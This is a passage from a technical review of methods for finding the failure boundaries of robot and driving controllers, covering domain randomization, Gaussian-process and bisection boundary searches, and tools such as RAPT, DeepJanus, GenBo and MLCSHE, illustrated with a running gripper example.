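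Their own example, where the answer is known, gives a similar result. A learned controller balances a cart on a slope, and beyond a certain angle the motor is too weak for any controller to succeed. The final distribution extends well past that angle when α is low, but is more conservative when α is higher, even though every policy handles the whole feasible range. So the edge of the distribution depends on α and doesn't mark the performance boundary.

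### Learning which conditions are hard

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) shares the initials ADR but works differently. The tester sets fixed ranges, and a second learned program, the sampler, proposes conditions within them. The policy runs once under the proposed conditions and once under default ones. A classifier tries to identify the altered run from the recorded motion, and the sampler earns a reward when the classifier succeeds. As the policy trains on the proposed conditions and improves, its behaviour under them becomes harder to distinguish from normal, and the sampler moves on to other conditions.

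The first test used a simulated lunar lander and varied only the strength of its engine. The sampler began with roughly uniform draws, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had learned to handle them, and finally moved to weak ones. The resulting policy landed well across nearly the whole range, while a policy trained on uniform draws failed with weak engines. On two real robot arms, policies trained with the sampler performed at least as well as those trained on uniform draws, and more consistently.

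The sampler also exposed a fault in the test ranges. In an early version, Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go as low as 6, and the sampler's proposals clustered at the low end. They checked the simulation and found that the lander almost always hit the ground too fast when the strength was below about 8, so they corrected the range before training any further. This is an advantage over ADR, whose edge would have stopped somewhere above the impossible region without showing what happened below it.

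However, the method searches for failures only indirectly. It rewards unusual behaviour, so a gripper that lifts slippery boxes with a slower, tighter grip could score as highly as one that drops them. It also has no special way of finding pocket B, because the sampler has no information about the pocket until one of its proposals lands there.

### Ranges that are not boxes

More recent methods replace the box with a shape that the computer learns. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, use a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns a simple random distribution into a complicated one while keeping its probabilities easy to calculate. Their method, GoFlow, maximises

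E[J(ξ)] + α·H(q) − β·D(q_old, q),

where the first term is the average score under the distribution q, the second rewards a wide spread, and the third penalises sudden changes from the previous distribution. The weights α and β set the balance between them.

A flow can follow a slanted boundary like region A's and represent several separate regions of success. Unlike ADR, it doesn't need a starting point at which the policy already works. If the policy fails at the calibrated environment, ADR's ranges never begin to grow. Curtis and colleagues tested learned policies on simulated tasks including walking robots, a quadcopter and gear insertion. GoFlow's policies succeeded over a larger share of the full parameter ranges than those of earlier methods. Curtis and colleagues call this "coverage", meaning a share of all conditions, not of the failure region.

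Pocket B would probably survive this method too, because cutting such a small area out of the distribution would barely change the average score.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a flow. It trains a controller for heating and cooling while varying 25 properties of the building. It draws candidate conditions uniformly, improves them with a few optimisation steps, then fits the flow to them. As in ADR, the distribution expands as the policy gets better.

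Curtis and colleagues also used the finished distribution on a robot. Their gear-inserting policy works without vision and tolerates only a limited error in how the gripper holds the gear. Before running the policy, the robot compares its estimate of the gear's position with the learned distribution. If the estimate is too uncertain for the policy to be likely to succeed, the robot first gathers more information, for instance by taking a closer look. The distribution records the policy's limits, much as the frozen ranges did for OpenAI, but it comes from training rather than a separate test.

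### Testing the policies afterwards

Researchers in this area mostly return to plain random sampling to evaluate their finished policies. Tiboni and colleagues used 10,000 uniform draws for the box-pushing task, and Curtis and colleagues used 4,096 for each of their tasks. For one simulated running robot, Tiboni and colleagues also tested a grid of values for two parameters while holding the rest at their defaults. This maps where the policy succeeds, but only in a two-dimensional slice of the parameter space.

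In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) come closest to combining ADR with random testing. They used ADR to train a gripper to pick up flat objects by first pushing them against the wall of a bin. They then ran the finished policy in 100 environments drawn at random from the ranges that ADR had reached. After that, they varied one parameter at a time, far enough to make performance drop.

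The policy trained with ADR did better in the 100 test environments than one trained in a fixed environment, but it had an advantage because those environments came from its own ranges. In a fairer comparison on the real robot, with ten test cases and ten attempts at each, the ADR policy succeeded 78% of the time and the other policy 33%. Most of the objects in the real robot tests were unlike anything in training.

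Sampling inside the final ranges is a sensible check on ADR because it tests the interior, which the edges passed through only once. But a hundred draws are too few to find rare failures reliably. Inside the gripper's even rectangle, 100 uniform draws have a 43% chance of finding any failure and a 6% chance of hitting pocket B. Reaching a 95% chance of hitting B would take about 4,700 draws.

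## Boundary search with a fitted model of performance

ADR turns each batch of episodes into one average and discards the rest. A boundary search keeps every result and uses all of them to choose the next condition, so that few episodes go to places where the outcome is already clear. It works in a loop:

1. Run the controller under a few conditions spread over the parameter space.
2. Fit a surrogate model to all the results so far. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts performance at untried parameter values.
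3. Score many untried conditions with an acquisition rule, a formula that gives high values where the model predicts a steep change in performance or where its prediction is uncertain.
4. Run the controller under the condition with the highest score, or under the best few hundred at once if a computing cluster is available.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 3 needs no simulation, so a tester can score thousands of conditions for each one that the controller faces.

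### Gaussian process regression

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and a formula known as the kernel defines "similar". A common choice is

k(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−‖ξ − ξ′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which equals 1 for identical conditions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. With ℓ = 0.2, the similarity is 0.88 for conditions 0.1 apart and 0.04 for conditions 0.5 apart.

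After n runs with results y, the model predicts a value μ and a standard deviation σ for any new condition:

μ(ξ) = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(ξ) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here k contains the similarities between ξ and the n tested conditions, and K contains the similarities among the tested conditions. The prediction μ is a weighted sum of the results y. The standard deviation σ is 0 at a tested condition and rises towards 1 far from all of them. The second formula does not include y, so, for a fixed kernel, σ depends only on which conditions were tested.

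An acquisition rule can then combine the slope of the prediction with its uncertainty:

I(ξ) = |∇μ(ξ)|^g · σ(ξ)^v,

where the tester chooses the exponents g and v. A larger g keeps the search close to known boundaries, and a larger v sends it into untested areas.

Suppose the gripper's friction stays at 0.3, at which it can lift loads up to 0.8. It lifts a load of 0.5 (y = 1) and drops a load of 1 (y = −1). The slope is steepest halfway between the two, so the next run uses a load of 0.75, which the gripper lifts. The next three runs use loads of roughly 0.88, 0.81 and 0.78, and they show that the boundary lies between 0.78 and 0.81. Each run cuts the remaining gap about in half.

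As written, the formulas make the model fit every result exactly, which is a mistake when outcomes are partly random. Adding a constant to the diagonal of K lets the prediction differ from individual results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to choose which trials of learned policies to run on real robots. Of four versions of the model compared on one task, the one with a minimum noise level of 0.1 converged fastest.

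### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The slope-and-uncertainty rule comes from the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed for US military test ranges. A range can run only a few live trials of an autonomous vehicle, so engineers want the most informative ones. In *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) argue that these lie next to a performance boundary, because engineers learn nothing from a trial whose outcome is certain.

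Mullins and colleagues' example is a simulated underwater vehicle that must cross a 2 km area to a goal and then reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, can move east–west and north–south, which gives six parameters. The hand-written controller steers around obstacles with a navigation algorithm called Tangent Bug, and turns back as soon as it estimates that the remaining distance exceeds what its charge allows. They kept the controller naive so that there would be boundaries to find.

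After the search, RAPT turns the list of runs into pairs that a range could use:

1. It sorts the runs into performance modes, which are types of outcome, successes included. Reaching the goal and reaching the recovery point are both pass-or-fail scores, so the vehicle has four modes. If the scores are continuous, such as the closest distance to the goal, mean-shift clustering finds groups of similar scores without knowing in advance how many there are.
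2. Within each mode, a second clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, groups runs that lie close together in the parameter space. Two separate regions with the same outcome therefore stay separate.
3. For each run, RAPT finds the nearest run in a different mode. If the two are closer than a set distance, it keeps them as a boundary pair.

A boundary pair is two nearly identical missions with different outcomes, such as when the vehicle returns home in only one of them. Comparing them shows an engineer which small change changed the outcome. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) also rank scenarios by how well they reveal changes in the vehicle's behaviour.

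Mullins and colleagues measured the accuracy of this sorting on three mathematical functions with known boundaries, so no controller was involved. Custom2d mixes peaks, slopes and cliffs. Plates2d and Plates3d consist of flat areas with sharp edges, in two and three dimensions. They also tried a simpler method that keeps the tenth of the runs with the steepest slopes and clusters those. In the table, precision is the share of runs labelled as close to a boundary that really are, and recall is the share of runs close to a boundary that receive the label:

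| Function | Steepest tenth: precision | Steepest tenth: recall | Mean-shift: precision | Mean-shift: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2d | 75.6% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Plates2d | 96.6% | 33.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Plates3d | 83.8% | 89.2% | 100% | 60.5% |

The runs came from Latin hypercube sampling, 5,000 in two dimensions and 15,000 in three, so the table evaluates the labelling, not the search. Mean-shift clustering identifies no false boundary pairs where the edges are sharp, but half of the pairs it identifies on the smoother function are false. If a controller's performance declines gradually, a tester should rerun a boundary pair to check it before building a live trial around it.

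### What a third dimension costs

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, gives the cost of the search itself. The table shows how many runs each method needed to cover 90% of the boundary, where a stretch of boundary counts as covered if a run lies within 1% of it. The first row is a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly and ignores the results:

| Method | Plates2D | Plates3D |
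|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 1,100 | 26,200 |
| Gaussian process search | 600 | 21,300 |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 500 | 12,100 |

With one extra parameter, the Gaussian process search needs 35 times as many runs, and its saving over even spacing shrinks from 45% to 19%. Much of the increase in runs is unavoidable because the boundary is a line in two dimensions and a surface in three, and any method needs far more points to cover a surface.

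Mullins devised the nearest-neighbour search to replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. The search scores a candidate by how much the results of the nearest runs differ, multiplied by the average distance to those runs, with exponents as before. It still achieves a saving of about 54% in three dimensions.

Irrelevant parameters make this search much less precise, because they make conditions look far apart when they are effectively the same. When Mullins added up to ten irrelevant inputs to Plates3D, the nearest-neighbour search lost about 90% of its precision and did no better than even spacing. A version that scales each parameter according to its estimated importance lost only about 15%.

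Mullins tried this improved version on a harder underwater mission with 18 parameters and another hand-written controller, again with deliberately poor decision-making. The search and a Sobol sequence were each allotted a million runs, of which about 883,000 and 850,000 produced valid results. The search found at least 50% more examples of the less common boundaries than the Sobol sequence did, but its runs were only about 10% closer to a boundary on average. The mission's true boundaries are unknown, so neither method's coverage of them can be measured.

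Random outcomes also degrade the search. If they only blur the boundary, the search still samples the right region until the blur covers most of the parameter space. Unexplained failures scattered throughout the space are worse, because the search treats each one as a new boundary and adds more runs around it. In Mullins's tests, the search's performance fell steeply as the rate of scattered errors rose from 0 to 10%, though it remained better than that of evenly spaced runs.

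### Sea trials

In November 2017, the RAPT team tested its predictions on a real Iver2 underwater vehicle at the US Navy's range at Keyport, Washington. The vehicle ran APL's hand-written controller. Mullins reports that the team simulated 150,000 missions with 13 parameters, and that 123,000 of those missions gave usable results. The team chose five boundary pairs because it had time at the range for only 24 runs in the water.

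The team then simulated another 2,000 small variations around each chosen mission. Most of the missions were much closer to a boundary than the first search had indicated, and some were next to boundaries that it had missed. The first search had used only overall mission success and safety, so it had put its runs along the boundaries of those two scores and sampled the space between them thinly. Changes in behaviour such as skipping a survey area lay in that space.

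In the water, the tides barely resembled the simulator's tide files, and the vehicle did not move at the simulated speed. Two pairs of missions still matched the simulation, though bad weather limited one of them to a single run per mission. In a third pair, the vehicle abandoned a waypoint as predicted but then took a different route. In the other two pairs, both missions fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the battery level or the time window. The boundaries existed on the real vehicle, but some had shifted by more than the distance between the two missions in a pair.

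The Navy kept the software at Keyport to design further tests. All of this evidence comes from hand-written controllers, and Mullins lists tests of learning systems as future work.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues did apply a Gaussian process search to a neural network, the runway detector described earlier. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, works with pure pass-or-fail results. It passes the output of the Gaussian process through an S-shaped curve to obtain f̂(ξ), a predicted failure probability between 0 and 1. On each iteration t, it then chooses three new conditions, each by a different acquisition rule:

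- Exploration: the condition with the highest σ(ξ) · p(ξ)^(1/αt).
- Boundary refinement: the condition with the highest [f̂(ξ)(1 − f̂(ξ)) + λσ(ξ)] · p(ξ)^(1/αt), with λ = 0.1.
- Failure sampling: a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(ξ).

As before, p(ξ) is the operating distribution. In the first two rules, the constant α controls how long p(ξ) influences the search, because the exponent 1/αt shrinks towards 0 as t grows and common conditions gradually lose their priority. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where the model predicts an even chance of failure, whereas RAPT searches for steep slopes. If the controller failed half the time across a broad plateau, Bayesian safety validation would treat the whole plateau as boundary, while RAPT would search its edge.

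Moss and colleagues first tested their method on three two-parameter problems with known answers and no controller. On one, where the failures fill two separate squares, the method's estimate of the failure probability was within 0.7% of the true value after 999 runs. Fitting the same Gaussian process to evenly spread or random points instead gave errors between 17% and 27%. The advantage was smaller on a problem with three smooth failure regions, where a plain grid came within 0.3% and their method within 0.1%.

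They then tried each rule separately on the two squares, with only 90 runs. Boundary refinement alone tended to stay near one failure region, and its estimate of the failure probability was off by 94%. Failure sampling alone found the most failures, in 71% of its runs, but its estimate was off by 22%. Exploration alone found failures in only 4% of its runs, but its error was 4.4%, close to the 3.6% for all three rules together. So most of the accuracy came from exploration, which doesn't take the boundary's location into account. The other two rules mainly supplied more failures to study, which the combination found in 30% of its runs.

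The runway detector only supplies position estimates to a controller, so it isn't a full controller. The search ran it 999 times and found 571 failures in several separate regions of its two-parameter space. The same number of random draws from the assumed operating distribution would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and had settled after just over 400 runs. This stability is only limited evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the estimate comes from the surrogate's predictions and would stay stable even if the search never reached one of the failure regions.

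### The edge of region A and pocket B

In the gripper example, 25 random starting runs have a 96% chance of including a failure in region A. The search then closes in on the edge as it did along the line of constant friction. The edge is about 0.71 long, so 36 well-placed runs could put a sample within 0.01 of every point on it. Even if the search needs several times as many runs to achieve this, it needs far fewer than random sampling.

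The model can wrongly predict a pass in pocket B. Suppose the gripper has passed at the four corners of a square of side 0.1 centred on B. With the kernel above and ℓ = 0.2, these four results alone give a prediction of 1.06 at the centre of B, where 1 is a pass and −1 a failure, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The true value, −1, is 33 standard deviations away. Because the model assumes that performance varies smoothly, it assigns almost no probability to a drop to −1 between four passes so close together.

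The slope of μ at that centre is zero, so RAPT's score there is also zero, however large the exponent on σ. Any part of A's edge where some uncertainty remains ranks higher.

Moss and colleagues use a rougher kernel, exp(−‖ξ − ξ′‖ / ℓ), which allows sudden changes between neighbouring conditions and so leaves more uncertainty between runs. With ℓ = 0.2 again, the prediction at the centre of B is still 1.04, but its standard deviation is 0.52. An exploration rule would eventually return to the area, but it would not favour B over any other gap of the same size. Guaranteeing a hit requires runs at most 0.02 apart in each direction, or 2,500 runs for the whole square. That is about a third of the 7,490 random draws needed for a 95% chance of a hit, but adding another parameter of the same kind raises the number of evenly spaced runs to 125,000.

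The operating distribution could help the search find B. If three-quarters of use falls in the small square around B, a search confined to that square would need only 100 runs to be sure of a hit. But the exploration rule can quickly reduce the priority given to the square. A setting there is 76 times as common in use as one elsewhere, but with α = 1 this raises its priority by a factor of only 1.5 by the tenth iteration. A smaller α keeps the search there for longer. If the search misses B, the estimated failure probability is about 3.1% instead of 3.9%, and nothing in the results suggests an error.

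If the model assumes no noise, one failure inside B makes the slope around that point very steep, so the next runs go there. Allowing for noise weakens this effect. With a noise variance of 0.1 and the smooth kernel, the model still predicts 0.55, a pass, at the centre of B immediately after the gripper has failed there. The noise setting that keeps the search from concentrating on unlucky episodes also makes it miss small regions of real failure. It is sensible to rerun every isolated failure a few times before letting the model smooth it away.

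Other surrogates avoid the smoothness assumption. Mullins and colleagues propose kernels whose length scale varies across the parameter space, so that one model can represent both broad and narrow features. Kanwal and colleagues use a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to choose scenes for learned VLA models. Their score is

α · p_fail + (1 − α) · d,

where p_fail is the predicted chance of failure, d is a scaled measure of how different the scene is from earlier ones, and α sets the balance. Decision trees can represent a small pocket with sharp edges. But they too learn about it only from a run that lands inside, so before then the search relies on d.

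### ROBOGATE's two stages

Some testers don't use a Gaussian process when there are many parameters. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses simple counting to find the failure boundary of a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The arm's controller is scripted by hand. Kim works for AgentAI, the company that makes the tool.

The first stage consists of 20,000 Latin hypercube runs. Half use a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper and eight parameters, including friction, mass, object size and errors in the arm's joint positions. The other half use a different arm with a suction gripper and only five parameters. The second stage adds 10,000 runs on the Franka arm alone, chosen as follows:

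1. Cut the range of each continuous parameter into ten equal bins.
2. Calculate the success rate in each bin, averaged over all the other parameters.
3. Keep the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The lowest and highest of these set a new, narrower range for the parameter.
4. Draw conditions from the box that the new ranges form. Kim also reserved 30% of the runs for objects with low friction and a mass of at least half a kilogram, where success seemed to fall fastest.

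The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of first-stage runs and 63.9% of second-stage runs. This change in the average success rate doesn't show that individual runs were near the boundary, though Kim takes it as confirmation that the method found the transition zone. By Kim's measure, the second stage covered 31.1% of the zone, less than the roughly 40% expected from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges.

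Kim then fitted a risk model, a logistic regression that predicts the probability of failure from the parameters. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.754 with the first stage alone and 0.780 with both stages.

This improvement is small and may not come from the boundary sampling. The second model was trained on twice as many Franka runs, and Kim does not describe a separate set of test runs for comparing the two models. Kim also claims an advantage over using all 20,000 runs for uniform sampling, but gives that option the same AUC, 0.754, as the 10,000 first-stage runs. The figure for sampling only near the boundary, 0.760, is an estimate. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because the same settings do not always produce the same result. Kim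 puts the best achievable AUC at about 0.85 to 0.90.

A simpler regression on friction and mass gives a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives a boundary friction of 0.43 for 0.1 kg and 0.82 for 1 kg, although Kim's text states 0.62 for 1 kg. Above about 1.4 kg, it requires more friction than any run had. The formula is easy to read but describes an average over the other six parameters, so an operator can't treat it as a safe limit for a particular object. The boundary also marks a 50% success rate, far below the 92% that ROBOGATE requires before deployment.

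The learned controllers in the study, seven VLA models, failed all 68 scenarios on a separate list, so there was no boundary between success and failure to map.

Binning one parameter at a time can miss the boundary when failures depend on a combination of parameters. In the gripper example, the success rate is between 30% and 70% only in the two lowest friction bins, from 0 to 0.2, and the two highest load bins, from 0.8 to 1. The box defined by these ranges lies entirely inside region A, so all 10,000 second-stage runs would fail and none would be on the boundary.

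Binning friction and load together fixes this case. Of the 100 cells, only the five that A's edge cuts in half have a success rate in the right range. Pocket B remains hidden because it lowers the success rate of the four cells it touches by only one percentage point each. Kim's data suggest that joint effects matter for the real task too, since the combination of friction and mass was one of the strongest predictors of success. But a joint grid over all five of ROBOGATE's continuous parameters would have 100,000 cells, ten for every Franka run in the first stage.

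## Boundary search from known passes and failures

A tester who already has one condition in which the controller passes and one in which it fails can find a point on the boundary without a surrogate model. The simplest method is bisection:

1. Run the controller halfway between the two conditions.
2. If it passes, the halfway point replaces the old pass. If it fails, the halfway point replaces the old failure.
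3. Repeat until the two conditions are close enough together.

In the earlier example, the gripper lifts the box at (0.5, 0.5) and drops it at (0.1, 0.9). Ten halvings shrink the gap between pass and failure to 1/1,024 of the original distance and locate the edge of region A at x = 0.25, y = 0.75. Because the search stays on the line between the two starting points, it would take the same ten runs with fifty parameters.

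However, bisection finds only a single point, and this line does not go near pocket B. Bisection can miss B even on a line that runs through it. On the line from the same failure to a pass at (0.9, 0.21), for example, the gripper passes at the halfway point, so bisection discards the half that contains B.

### Outwards from one failure

Bisecting along many lines gives an outline of a failure region. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) start from one known failure and step outwards until the program passes. They then halve the step and turn back, and turn outwards again once the program fails. The last failure they find lies just inside the boundary. They collect many such points and estimate the region by their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

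There are two methods for choosing the search directions. The fixed method moves each parameter up and down on its own, and one version adds the diagonals. With the diagonals, there are eight directions for the gripper, but 1,044 for a controller with ten parameters. The diverse method draws several random directions and picks the one that differs most from those it has already used.

Searching from the gripper's failure at (0.1, 0.9) in the four directions along the axes gives a hull that covers 64% of region A by area. Adding the four diagonals raises this to 76%.

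Huang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated failure regions of known shape, in two to four dimensions, and measured coverage as the share of each region's volume inside the hull. Among regions 100 times as long as they were wide, the fixed method covered 100% of some that lined up with the axes but less than 10% of some at an angle. Rotation hardly affected the diverse method, which therefore seems the safer choice when failures depend on a combination of parameters. Both methods covered less when the regions had more dimensions or were thinner.

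They also tried the methods on six short hand-written numerical programs with planted bugs, none of which was a controller. These programs run almost instantly, so collecting thousands of boundary points is easy. The search for each point ends only after 20 attempts in a row without a new failure, so 1,000 points take at least 20,000 runs. In a driving simulator that needs five minutes per run, 20,000 runs would take 69 days.

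Their methods assume a single convex failure region. If there are several, Huang and colleagues suggest searching separately from one failure in each, but the tester first has to know which failures are in the same region. In the gripper example, two-thirds of a single hull around A and B would be passes. A quick check is to run the controller at a few points on the straight line between two failures. If it passes at any of them, the two failures don't share a convex region.

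### Pairs of roads at the frontier

Bisection doesn't suit every parameter space. For instance, averaging the parameters of two winding roads can produce a road that crosses itself. Evolutionary search avoids this problem by making small random changes to a population of candidates, discarding any that are invalid, and keeping the best for the next round.

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, use it to search directly for boundary pairs of one pass and one failure, which RAPT picks out only after its search. They call the set of all such pairs the frontier of behaviours. In their tool, DeepJanus, each candidate is a pair of roads with two scores:

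- Spread: s − k·dist(m₁, m₂), which the search maximises. Here s is the distance to the nearest pair already in an archive, m₁ and m₂ are the two roads, and k is a constant.
- Closeness to the frontier: e(m₁)·e(m₂), which the search minimises. Here e is the car's smallest margin from the edge of its lane during the run, and is negative if the car leaves the lane.

The product is positive when the car stays in its lane on both roads or leaves it on both, and it shrinks as either road approaches the boundary. If the car stays in its lane on only one road, the pair is on the frontier and its second score becomes −1. The archive keeps a frontier pair if it is far enough from all the others. If two pairs are too similar, the archive keeps the one whose roads are closer together.

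Riccio and Tonella tested a learned controller that steers from camera images. They trained a good version on a set that included 30 types of road, and a poor version on a single wavy road. They checked the failing road in each frontier pair against US highway guidelines, which set a minimum bend radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only 1 of the good version's 142 failing roads met the guideline, and only by 0.4 feet, compared with 56 of the poor version's 229.

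This is useful evidence that the good version's boundary lies mostly among roads that shouldn't be built. It isn't a failure rate, and because nobody knows the whole boundary, it doesn't show how many permitted roads the search missed. All the tests took place on a clear day.

The second score guides the search towards a failure only if margins shrink as the search approaches it. Suppose the gripper's tester scores each successful lift by its spare friction, x + 0.5 − y. This score falls to zero at the edge of region A, so the search would move there. Around pocket B the score is about 1, twice its value at the centre of the square, so the search would move away from B.

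### Changing the state of the car

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* leaves the road and the weather alone and changes the position, speed and heading of the car. Its tool, GenBo, looks for states that cause failures on a track that the controller can normally complete:

1. Take a state from a lap in which an autopilot drove without trouble, and make a slightly different copy of it. Start the controller from both states. It passes if it keeps the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds.
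2. If it passes from both, shift the pair up to three times. Each shift moves the car further from the centre of the lane, speeds it up or turns it further from the direction of the road.
3. Run the last pair. If the controller fails from both states, bisect the sequence of pairs to find one with a pass and a failure. If it passes from both, keep shifting.
4. Save the boundary pair and start again from another state.

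The states in a pair differ by at most 40 cm, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. In one pair, the controller keeps the car on the road when it starts at about 24 km/h but not at about 27 km/h.

The experiments used Dave-2, a learned steering controller, at four stages of training. A search of up to 400 runs found an average of 10.7 boundary pairs for the least trained version, 5.9 for the most trained, and 1.3 for the hand-written autopilot that had supplied the training data. A simpler evolutionary search, which kept whichever change took the car further off centre, averaged 5.2, 0.8 and 0 pairs for the same three controllers.

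GenBo's pairs can also supply training data. The two best versions of Dave-2 were retrained from scratch with added recordings of the autopilot driving from each failing state. On eight new tracks, the average success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for one version and from 18.8% to 32.5% for the other. The improvement was uneven, and each retrained version still failed in at least 99% of runs on four of the eight tracks.

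It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on finding the boundary, because any recordings of an autopilot recovering from awkward positions might help. Pairs from the simpler search raised success to 22.8% and 19.5%, but that search supplied far fewer pairs. A fairer comparison would add the same number of recordings from randomly chosen states.

Some of GenBo's states may never occur in ordinary driving. The car normally slows down as it steers more sharply, but GenBo can place it at the entrance to a bend at full speed.

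### When repeated runs disagree

In GenBo's experiments, the same starting state did not always give the same result, because small timing differences could change the sequence of images the controller received. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, calls a test flaky if repeated runs of the same input sometimes pass and sometimes fail. She distinguishes this from non-robust behaviour, in which a small change to the input unexpectedly flips the result. The two are easy to confuse, because a 3 km/h difference between the tests in a boundary pair may seem to have changed the result when the results differed only by chance.

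Bisection can give badly wrong results when a controller passes or fails by chance at the same point. Suppose the failure rate along a line is 0 up to 40% of the way, rises steadily to 100% at the 60% mark, and stays there. With one run per point, 91% of searches end where the controller fails in at least 19% of episodes. Ten halvings narrow the answer to a thousandth of the line, a precision that is meaningless here. An operator who can tolerate a 5% failure rate needs the point 41% of the way along, which the search will rarely find.

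GenBo reruns each new boundary pair three times and keeps it if the two states give different results at least twice. At the end of the search, it runs every saved pair ten more times and keeps those whose results differ at least once. The paper calls boundary pairs inherently flaky, which justifies some leniency, but one difference in ten runs is very weak evidence of a boundary. If the controller fails half the time from both states, there is no boundary between them. Such a pair still has a 50% chance of passing the first check and is almost certain to pass the second, assuming a difference counts whichever state fails.

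Comparing the failure rates of the two states would be a better test, but it would require many runs. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 50% with 80% probability takes about 90 runs of each state.

Some testers discard flaky tests. Aliashrafi Jodat objects that identifying them takes many resource-intensive runs. In a boundary search, discarding flaky tests also removes the conditions with intermediate failure rates, which show where the failure rate changes.

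### A boundary between failure rates

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* makes a related objection to DeepJanus: a pass and a failure can lie side by side deep inside a region where failures are rare. Its own method, MLCSHE, defines the boundary by the share of failures among nearby runs. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for that share, from l to u, and gives each condition the score

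max(|u − p|, |l − p|) / max(p, 1 − p),

where p is the tolerable share, 10% in the experiments. A low score means that the local failure rate is close to 10% and that there are enough nearby runs to be fairly sure of it.

MLCSHE searches combinations of driving scenarios and sets of outputs from one component, here the obstacle detector of a driving system called Pylot. The search replaces the outputs of the detector, a neural network, with invented ones, such as a pedestrian who isn't there. The results therefore show which detection errors would be dangerous, but not which errors this detector makes. Engineers could use them to build a monitor that steps in when the detector's output becomes risky, and the monitor would remain useful after the detector is retrained.

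Each combination has 29 parameters: 7 for the scenario and 22 for up to two detected obstacles. MLCSHE splits them between two populations:

1. Create ten random scenarios and ten random sets of detector outputs.
2. Combine each member with members of the other population and simulate the combinations. A run fails if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.
3. Give each member the best score among its combinations.
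4. Keep the best member of each population and up to two others that differ enough from it. These become the partners for the next round.
5. Breed and mutate each population separately, then return to step 2.

The experiment compared MLCSHE with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm that evolves all 29 parameters together. Each method had about 1,300 simulations per search, and each search was repeated ten times. The table gives the average number of distinct boundary cases, where any two must differ by more than 20% of the maximum possible distance:

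| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

No method could meet the criterion in the first row, because a score below 0.01 requires more than 4,000 runs in a single neighbourhood, over three times the whole budget. The genetic algorithm had the best score, 0.03, probably because it concentrated its runs in a few places, which narrows the confidence intervals there.

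The results in the last row mean little because the threshold is too lenient. By the formula, ten nearby runs with no failures are enough for a score below 0.2, so some of these "boundary" cases may lie in a safe region. This can't happen at thresholds of 0.10 or below, and at 0.10 MLCSHE found three times as many cases as the genetic algorithm. That result is the best evidence for splitting the search in two, although it comes from one driving system and one component.

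This definition, like the noise setting in a Gaussian process, can hide small failure regions along with stray failures. In the gripper example, if the neighbourhoods are circles with a radius above about 0.036, pocket B cannot make up 10% of any of them. B would then have no boundary, even if the tester had run every condition in the square.

### Failure regions as readable rules

An engineer usually wants a description of the failure region as well as a list of points on its edge. A decision tree can provide one, because it splits the runs again and again by simple conditions, such as whether the pedestrian's speed is at least 7.2 km/h. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, use the tree to steer the search as well:

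1. Run an evolutionary search over the whole parameter space.
2. Fit a decision tree to all the runs so far, labelled as critical failures or not.
3. Pick out the final groups, or leaves, in which more than half the runs are critical.
4. Start a new evolutionary search inside each of these leaves, then return to step 2.

They tested an industrial emergency braking system, which uses a written rule based on time to collision to decide when to check an object with its camera. A run was critical if the system recognised a pedestrian but the car still hit them at more than 30 km/h. The tests varied the weather, the road shape, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction.

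In an early tree, 21% of 1,200 runs were critical. The figure was 69% on curved roads with a radius of 10 to 40 metres when the pedestrian's heading was below 218.6 degrees and their speed was at least 7.2 km/h. After more rounds, the tree had three narrower critical regions, where 63% to 83% of runs were critical. The method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than the same evolutionary search without trees. Three engineers at the researchers' industrial partner said the rules would help them debug the system and choose hardware changes.

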